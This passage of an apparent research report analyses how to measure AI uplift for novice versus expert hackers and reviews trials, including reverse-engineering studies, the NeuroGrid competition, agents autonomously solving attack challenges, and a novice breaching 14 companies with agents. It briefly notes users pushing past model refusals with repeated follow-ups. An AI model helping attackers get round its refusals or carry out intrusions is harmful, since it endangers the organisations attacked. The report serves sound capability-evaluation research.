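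Odds ratios can help when the tasks are already fixed. In the table, AI multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 for both tiers on all three tasks, which correctly indicates an equal gain in ability. This works only if the Rasch model is roughly right, and no choice of scale helps when almost nobody succeeds. If none of the 40 people in a cell completes a task, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9%, so AI could have doubled novices' chances from 3% to 6% without the trial detecting it.

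### Skill scores with low reliability

Random error in a pre-test makes γ look closer to zero. People with high scores include some who were lucky, and people with low scores include some who had a bad day, so the two groups differ less in real skill than in their scores. If the errors are unrelated to skill:

expected estimate of γ = reliability × true γ

The example pre-test of three hacking challenges had a reliability of 0.43. If uplift actually falls by 10 percentage points for each unit of ability, researchers using that test would on average find a fall of only 4.3 points per unit. If they measured it per standard deviation of the observed scores, they would find a fall of 6.6 points, because γ is then multiplied by the square root of the reliability. The trial would also need about 2.3 times as many people to detect the interaction as it would with a perfect measure.

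A poor pre-test doesn't distort the estimate of average uplift in this way, because researchers know for certain who had access to AI. A trial can therefore estimate the average uplift well and still fail to detect that AI greatly narrows the skill gap.

A longer pre-test is the best remedy. Sixteen challenges at the ideal difficulty would raise the reliability to 0.80 and the estimated fall from 4.3 points to 8. Researchers can also divide the estimate by the reliability, which turns −4.3 back into −10. They must divide the confidence interval too, so −4.3 ± 3 becomes −10 ± 7. The correction removes the bias but doesn't strengthen the evidence for an interaction.

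To make this correction, researchers need the pre-test's reliability among their own participants, which they can estimate by giving them two equivalent versions of the test and correlating the scores. A figure from a more varied group would be too high, making the correction too small. Dividing by reliability also corrects only for random error, so it won't help if the test measures textbook knowledge instead of hacking ability.

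### Comparing times only among people who finished

Researchers often want to know whether AI makes people faster, but only those who finish a task have a completion time. Comparing finishers is misleading when AI changes who finishes. Aguirre and colleagues' speed comparison has this weakness because it covers only participants who completed a challenge.

Suppose each arm has 100 novices and 100 experts, and AI halves the completion time of everyone who could finish without it. It also lets another 20 novices finish, though slowly.

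| | Control arm | AI arm | Average time among finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20 finish in 2 hours | 20 finish in 1 hour and 20 in 3 hours | 2 hours in both arms |
| Experts | 80 finish in 1 hour | 80 finish in half an hour | 1 hour, then half an hour with AI |

AI doubled the speed of both experts and capable novices, and it also doubled the number of novices who finished. Because the additional finishers were slower, AI appears not to speed novices up, and researchers might conclude that it widens the gap. The opposite bias would occur if the AI's refusals made the slowest novices give up, because only fast ones would remain and AI would appear to speed novices up.

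One remedy is to include everyone and count those who don't finish as having used the full time. With an eight-hour limit, AI cuts novices' average from 6.8 hours to 5.6 and experts' from 2.4 to 2.0. Novices save 1.2 hours and experts 0.4, but both averages fall by about a sixth. These averages depend on the time limit, so researchers should also plot the share of each group that has finished by each point in time.

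This method combines speed with the chance of finishing. Researchers can usually only set limits on how AI affects the speed of people who would have finished anyway. In the example, 20 of the 40 novices who finished with AI would have finished without it, but researchers can't tell which. AI cut their average time from two hours to one if they were the fastest of the 40, but raised it to three if they were the slowest. This calculation assumes that AI never stops anyone from finishing.

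### Tiers built from the control arm's results

Some researchers define skill tiers by predicting everyone's unaided result from a regression fitted to the control arm. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) shows that this can cause substantial bias. Unlucky control participants tend to land in the lower tier, which makes AI appear to narrow the skill gap.

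An extreme case shows how large the bias can be. Suppose AI has no effect, the control arm has 50 people, and results have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The researchers predict results from five characteristics that have nothing to do with hacking. By chance, these will explain about 10% of the variation in the control arm. If the researchers split everyone at the median prediction, the control arm's "novices" will score about 6 points below average and its "experts" about 6 points above, while both tiers in the AI arm will score about the same. AI will appear to help novices by about 6 points and harm experts by about 6, and the method will have created the entire 12-point difference. With 500 people in the control arm, the false difference would still be about 4 points.

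A pre-test score with a cutoff chosen in advance avoids the problem, as does a separate pilot. Leaving each control participant out of the regression that predicts their result removes most of the bias. However, this can slightly overcorrect when the characteristics are weak predictors, because leaving out someone with a low result raises the average of the rest.

Another option is to split the control arm in half at random, fit the regression to one half, and compare the AI arm only with the other half. Nobody's own result then affects their tier. Each split leaves only half of the control arm for the comparison, so researchers repeat the process with many random splits and average the estimates.

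### Skill itself is not randomized

A trial can randomly assign access to AI, but not hacking skill. Experts may also be older, more motivated or less used to AI than novices. Even a perfect estimate of γ would therefore show that uplift differs between the tiers, but not that hacking skill causes the difference.

Hacking skill could be a marker for something else that determines how much AI helps. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, gives a similar example of a drug whose effect depends on a gene that also influences hair colour. The drug may work better for people with one hair colour than for those with another, but dyeing someone's hair would not change how well it works.

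A government that wants to know which of today's attackers would gain most from AI doesn't need to know why uplift differs between skill tiers, provided that the trial's participants resemble those attackers. But to predict what will happen as novices get more training, it needs to know whether skill itself changes the uplift.

In the earlier example, AI added 40 points for people used to AI and 10 for everyone else, and γ was −15 points only because more of the novices were used to AI. To adjust for this, researchers can add AI experience, A, to the model:

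Y = α + τT + βS + γTS + δA + φTA + error

In this case φ is 30 points and γ is zero, which correctly attributes the difference to AI experience. The TA term is essential to this result. Paskov and colleagues list controlling for AI skill among the remedies practitioners use, but adding only δA accounts for how AI experience affects results in both arms, not for how it affects uplift. In this example γ would remain at −15.

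Other characteristics can also hide an effect of skill. Suppose experts gain 15 points more than novices with the same AI experience because they can spot the AI's mistakes. If the experts' lack of AI experience lowers their average uplift by 15 points, the two effects cancel and γ is zero. Researchers might then conclude that skill doesn't affect uplift.

Adjustment works only for characteristics that researchers have measured, and motivation is hard to measure. According to *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (Bansak, 2017), researchers can interpret such an estimate causally only if they assume that, after adjustment, no unmeasured characteristic explains the link between skill and uplift. They can't prove this, but they can calculate how strong an unmeasured characteristic would have to be to explain the result. Each added interaction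 also requires more data, so a small trial can adjust for only one or two characteristics.

Researchers could avoid the assumption by randomizing skill as well. They would offer a hacking course to a random half of a set of novices, then give AI to a random half of each group. On average, the four resulting groups would differ only in whether they were offered the course and whether they had AI, so γ would measure how the offer of training changes the uplift. But a course of a few weeks can't turn a novice into an experienced penetration tester, so the result would apply only to the early stages of learning.

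## What trials have found for novices and experts

The few studies that compare AI's effect on weaker and stronger hackers mostly find a larger gain for the weaker ones, but none establishes that AI narrows the gap, because the samples were small or the groups weren't comparable. Four studies provide the main evidence. Aguirre and colleagues tested people on attacks, as did Wan and colleagues. Basque, Doria and colleagues tested them on reverse engineering in *Decompiling the Synergy*, and Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares teams in the NeuroGrid competition. "Novice" and "expert" meant something different in each study.

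| Study | Weaker group | Stronger group | Who had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 31 Meta employees with technical jobs outside security | 31 Meta employees expert in attacking systems | Everyone, on the second of two tasks |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices | "Technical" participants, some with a cybersecurity background | A randomly chosen half |
| Basque and colleagues | 24 self-described novices | 24 self-described experts | Everyone, on one of two tasks, chosen at random |
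| Hack The Box | Lower-ranked teams | The top 5% of teams | Teams that chose to enter with AI |

### Completing an attack

In the 2024 study by Wan and colleagues, novices completed 22% more phases of an attack with the AI model Llama 3 405B than without it, and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither change in completed phases was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

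Everyone worked without AI first, so practice could explain the novices' gain. Comparing novices with experts would cancel out the effect of practice only if an hour of it helped both groups equally. It probably helps novices more, since experts already know the techniques, so practice alone could look like skill levelling. The researchers could have separated the effect of practice from that of AI by having a random half of each group start with AI. The study is mainly of historical interest because it tested a chatbot from mid-2024.

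Aguirre and colleagues ran a better test at the research organisation RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. UK AISI commissioned it to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Half of the 157 participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the easiest of three attack chains, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants, though the trial's uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so a floor effect hides any difference between novices and technical participants there.

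Aguirre and colleagues' online summary doesn't define the tiers or describe how the researchers screened people or assigned them to the arms. It also omits the number of people in each tier, their completion rates and the confidence intervals. Without the completion rates, readers can't tell how much of the gap AI closed. An 18-point rise could take novices from 2% to 20% or from 60% to 78%. Technical participants may also have had little room to improve on the easiest chain.

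The trial was also far too small to show that the 13-point difference in uplift is real. If the two tiers were about equal in size and success rates were near 30%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −16 to 42 points.

Novices' uplift was largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both, and did not simply make every step easier.

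Onboarding alone could produce uplifts like those in the trial. In a hypothetical four-step chain, novices have a 40% chance of passing the first step and a 70% chance at each later one. Technical participants have a 90% chance at the first step and 80% at each later one. If AI raises only the first-step chance, to 90% for novices and 100% for technical participants, novices' completion rate rises by 17 points, from 14% to 31%, and technical participants' rises by 5, from 46% to 51%.

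On a longer chain, with nine later steps instead of three, the same AI would raise novices' completion rate only from 1.6% to 3.6%. This may partly explain why almost nobody finished the harder chains.

However, AI may have helped more with the later steps than it seems. If researchers compare only the people who reach a step, the AI arm will include weaker novices who would have got stuck earlier without it. For example, 20 strong novices might reach the second step in each arm, and AI might raise their chance of passing it from 50% to 70%. If AI also gets 20 weaker novices to that step, and 30% of them pass, the AI arm's pass rate is 50%, the same as the control arm's, so AI appears not to help with the second step.

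AI may also have sped up novices more than technical participants. Among people who completed a challenge, AI users were 2.2 times faster than the control arm in the novice tier and 1.4 times faster in the technical tier. These differences were not statistically significant either, and comparing only the people who finished can be misleading.

The models' safety restrictions probably reduced the uplift. Half of the AI users had at least one request refused, and 40% of those (about one AI user in five) needed three or more follow-ups. Attackers using a model without such restrictions might gain more. The summary doesn't break refusals down by tier, so it is unclear whether they affected the gap between tiers.

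The trial therefore gives weak evidence that AI helps novices more than technically skilled people on an easy attack. It provides no evidence about experts, because it was designed to study people below expert level.

### Understanding a program

Basque and colleagues found clearer signs of skill levelling, but on a narrower task. Their 48 participants each analysed two small programs by reading the code without running it. They had an AI assistant for only one program, chosen at random, and saw the programs in random order, so practice could not systematically favour the AI condition. For each program, they then explained in writing how someone could obtain its flag. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, and the study's main measure, the understanding rate, was this score divided by the minutes spent.

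Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a 99% increase when calculated from the unrounded averages (p = 0.03). Experts' average barely changed. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, and concluded that AI had brought novices up to the experts' rate.

Participants classified themselves as novices or experts, and the researchers checked these labels against their experience and scores. Experts reported an average of six years of experience in reverse engineering and novices two, so the "novices" were not beginners. Experts also scored higher in what the paper describes as work done without AI, averaging 4.79 points to the novices' 3.12.

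That second check may not have measured unaided skill. The paper also gives average scores for each program, which cover work both with and without AI. Averaging these across the two programs gives 4.8 for experts and 3.1 for novices, almost exactly the same as in the check. Unless AI left both groups' average scores unchanged, the check must have included work done with AI. This would also explain why the paper gives two different figures for novices' unaided rate. The check gives 0.06, about halfway between the 0.04 and 0.07 in the main comparison.

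The novice and expert labels are still somewhat informative, because experts did better overall. But if AI really left the scores unchanged, it only helped novices work faster and did not help them understand the program any better.

The understanding rate can also be higher for people who stop early. Someone who earns two points and gives up after ten minutes has a rate of 0.20, while someone who solves the challenge, earning all eight points in 64 minutes, has a rate of 0.125. The study included people with incomplete or wrong solutions, so early stopping could have affected the averages. A government worried about attacks would care more about how many people fully solved the challenge.

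Basque and colleagues also tested each tier separately, not whether the effect of assistance differed between tiers, so the study doesn't establish that novices gained more. The published rates are too heavily rounded to calculate that difference precisely. The lack of a significant difference between assisted novices and experts also doesn't show that they were equal. With 24 people in each group, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

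Another of the study's results suggests that a gap remained between novices and experts. The ten people with the highest understanding rates when using AI were five novices and five experts, while the ten with the lowest were nine novices and one expert. If novices and experts performed equally well with AI, a split as lopsided as nine to one would occur only about 1% of the time. AI seems to have helped some novices perform like strong experts while leaving others far behind.

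Experts may have gained little because AI made them much faster on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms but slower on two custom-written ones. Three participants reported a nonexistent vulnerability after the AI suggested it, and each spent more than three times as long as average on the function involved. Participants who more often asked the AI to find vulnerabilities tended to understand the program less well, although they may have asked because they were already stuck.

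In the reverse-engineering study, previous experience with AI didn't predict how well people did with it, but in the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, players with more AI expertise generally scored higher. One possible reason is that most people in the first study used prompts the researchers had written, so they needed less skill at prompting. Everyone in that study was also supposed to have used AI for reverse engineering before, so it can't show how complete newcomers to AI would do.

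The study is fairly good evidence that AI models from 2024 helped less experienced people analyse small programs faster. It is weaker evidence that experts gained less, and it doesn't show that novices with AI could replace experts.

### Competing in teams

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition was much larger than any of these studies. Over three days in November 2025, 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. Among the AI teams, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams.

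The AI teams' advantage was smaller near the top of the ranking. Hack The Box reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human-only teams overall, 2.84 times in the top 25%, 2.3 times in the top 10% and 1.69 times in the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. This looks like skill levelling, in which AI helps weaker teams most.

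But Hack The Box sorted teams by final ranking, which AI could affect, not by baseline skill. This can make the advantage shrink towards the top even if AI helps every team equally. In the following invented competition, 100 teams compete without AI and 100 equally skilled teams compete with it. AI doubles the number of challenges every team solves.

| Baseline skill | Teams in each group | Solved without AI | Solved with AI |
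|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| High | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| **Average of all teams** | | **4.8** | **9.6** |

The top quarter of the 200 teams consists of the 50 that solved at least 12 challenges. Ten of them are human-only teams, which solved 12 each. The other 40 are AI teams, which solved 15 on average, because 30 of them are medium-skill teams that AI lifted into the top quarter. In the top quarter, AI teams therefore solved only 1.25 times as many challenges as human-only teams, compared with twice as many overall. Hack The Box could avoid this problem by ranking AI and human-only teams separately, but a ceiling effect could still shrink the advantage among teams that had few challenges left to solve.

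Teams also chose whether to enter with AI rather than being assigned at random, although Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the largest controlled comparison of its kind. A team that sets up an AI agent before a competition may be more committed than one that signs up on a whim, and more than half of the active human-only teams solved nothing. Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, which its report encourages employers to buy.

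Hack The Box calculated its headline figure of 3.2 by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' for each challenge, then averaging these ratios. Challenges that almost nobody solved counted as much as ones that many teams solved. For example, if 40% of AI teams and 20% of human-only teams solve one challenge, the ratio is 2. If 5% and 1% solve another, the ratio is 5. The average ratio is then 3.5, although AI teams solved only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team.

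Where AI seems to help most also depends on whether its advantage is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Hack The Box reports that the ratio peaked at 3.89 on medium-difficulty challenges, compared with 2.40 on the easiest. But AI teams solved the easiest challenges 42.6% of the time and human-only teams 19.1%, a lead of 23.5 percentage points. On the next level up, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, so the lead fell to about 14 points even though the ratio was higher.

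Reports conflict on how fast the AI teams were. Hack The Box says they were 43% faster across all teams that solved anything, and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower on average across all teams that solved anything. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

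The figures of 43% faster and 12.5% slower could both be right because they describe different teams. The 43% figure is harder to reconcile with Help Net Security's account, unless the two use different measures. Hack The Box used the median solve time for each challenge and warns readers not to dismiss AI's speed because of aggregate totals, so those totals may have looked worse for AI.

NeuroGrid's results thus seem to show skill levelling in the number of challenges solved but a widening gap in speed. A later Hack The Box report says AI is most valuable when people who already understand the problem direct it. The speed figures fit that claim, but the solve rates suggest the opposite. Because the company measured neither baseline skill nor uplift, the results can't show which description is right.

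### When AI does the hacking

The studies above mostly tested people who worked with AI step by step, but agents can do much more of the work themselves. In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the RAND trial's challenges to Claude Code, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had eight hours and chatbots from 2025, and almost all failed the harder challenges.

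The researchers gave Claude Code simple prompts and intervened only when a program stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. They did not test this with novices, who might struggle with the installation or not notice that a program had frozen. They also changed both the models and the way of using them, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. In at least one run, a model also benefited from progress that a different model had already made on the same system.

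A simple calculation shows how agents could erase the skill gap. Assume that an agent solves a task by itself with probability *a*, and that if it fails, the person still has their usual chance *h* of solving it without AI:

chance of success with AI = a + (1 − a) × h

The table uses a novice who succeeds 5% of the time without AI and an expert who succeeds 50% of the time.

| Agent's success rate on its own | Novice with agent | Expert with agent | Gap |
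|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 50% | 45 points |
| 50% | 52.5% | 75% | 22.5 points |
| 90% | 90.5% | 95% | 4.5 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gap between novices and experts is proportional to the share of tasks that the agent fails, so a person's baseline skill makes no difference once the agent solves every task.

The calculation assumes that novices and experts get equally good work from the agent. This is reasonable when the goal is to find a flag, because the agent can keep trying until it finds one, and nobody needs to judge whether it has succeeded. Agents may do better without a novice's help. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, poor prompts and missing context often held players back more than the model's reasoning did, and the best agent working alone outperformed nearly every team.

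Extra computing power can also replace some skill. UK AISI found that more computing power improved agents' results on simulated attacks by up to 59%, and the operator needed no technical skill to get that improvement. A novice with a larger budget could therefore outperform a more skilled person who can't afford to run the agent for as long.

Expertise matters more if it helps people direct the agent. Suppose that on an open-ended task, an expert can steer the agent to a 60% success rate and a novice to only 10%. With the same unaided success rates as before, the expert would succeed 80% of the time with AI and the novice 14.5%. The gap between them would grow from 45 percentage points to about 66.

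Open-ended attacks give experts more chances to steer the agent, because someone has to choose targets and recognise when the agent has misread a result. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the agent never got into the internal network on its own, but most people working with it did. The trial doesn't show whether more experienced people steered it better. The agent also used a different model from those in the RAND follow-up, so the open-ended task may not be the only reason it failed on its own.

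Real attackers may not need to work to a professional standard. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes an inexperienced attacker who broke into 14 companies using AI agents. The attacker's work had serious gaps, which suggests that AI enabled the attacker to break in but not to work as carefully as an expert. One case can't show how often novices succeed, and careless attackers are probably more likely to be discovered.

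*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* reports that an agent made CTF challenges easier to approach for a learner with no penetration-testing experience by giving the work more structure. Because the study had only one participant, it can't show how much that person would have achieved without AI.

Harder tests may not bring the skill gap back for long. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK’s Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn’t Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the most difficult simulated network that UK AISI has built. Before that result, in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues called for tests with defenders who try to detect and stop the attack, because simulations without them might soon be too easy for AI. Experts might do better in such tests if they know how to avoid attention, but the results would also depend on the defenders' skill.

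### Other occupations

Studies of other kinds of work have found that AI can either narrow or widen skill gaps. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Less experienced and lower-skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. It helped owners whose businesses were already doing well and hurt those whose businesses were doing badly. Customer-support agents face many similar problems with known answers, while business owners have to decide which problems to work on and which advice to follow. If the same distinction holds in hacking, AI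 would narrow the gap on CTF challenges and could widen it in open-ended attacks.

Biology trials had no expert tier, but they show how much novices' uplift can depend on the task. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI substantially improved novices' results on computer-based problems.

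The laboratory result may already be out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed participants' conversations with the AI and found that it often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Bad advice is likely to hurt novices most, because experts are better at recognising it. More accurate models could therefore narrow the gap between novices and experts that earlier models left open or widened.

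AI may narrow the performance gap between novices and experts without narrowing the gap in skill. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 52 software developers. Those with AI scored lower on a test of their understanding of the material, except when they had used AI for explanations instead of handing over the work. Similarly, a novice hacker who lets an agent do everything may complete the same attack as an expert but be no more capable than before when the agent fails or refuses to help.
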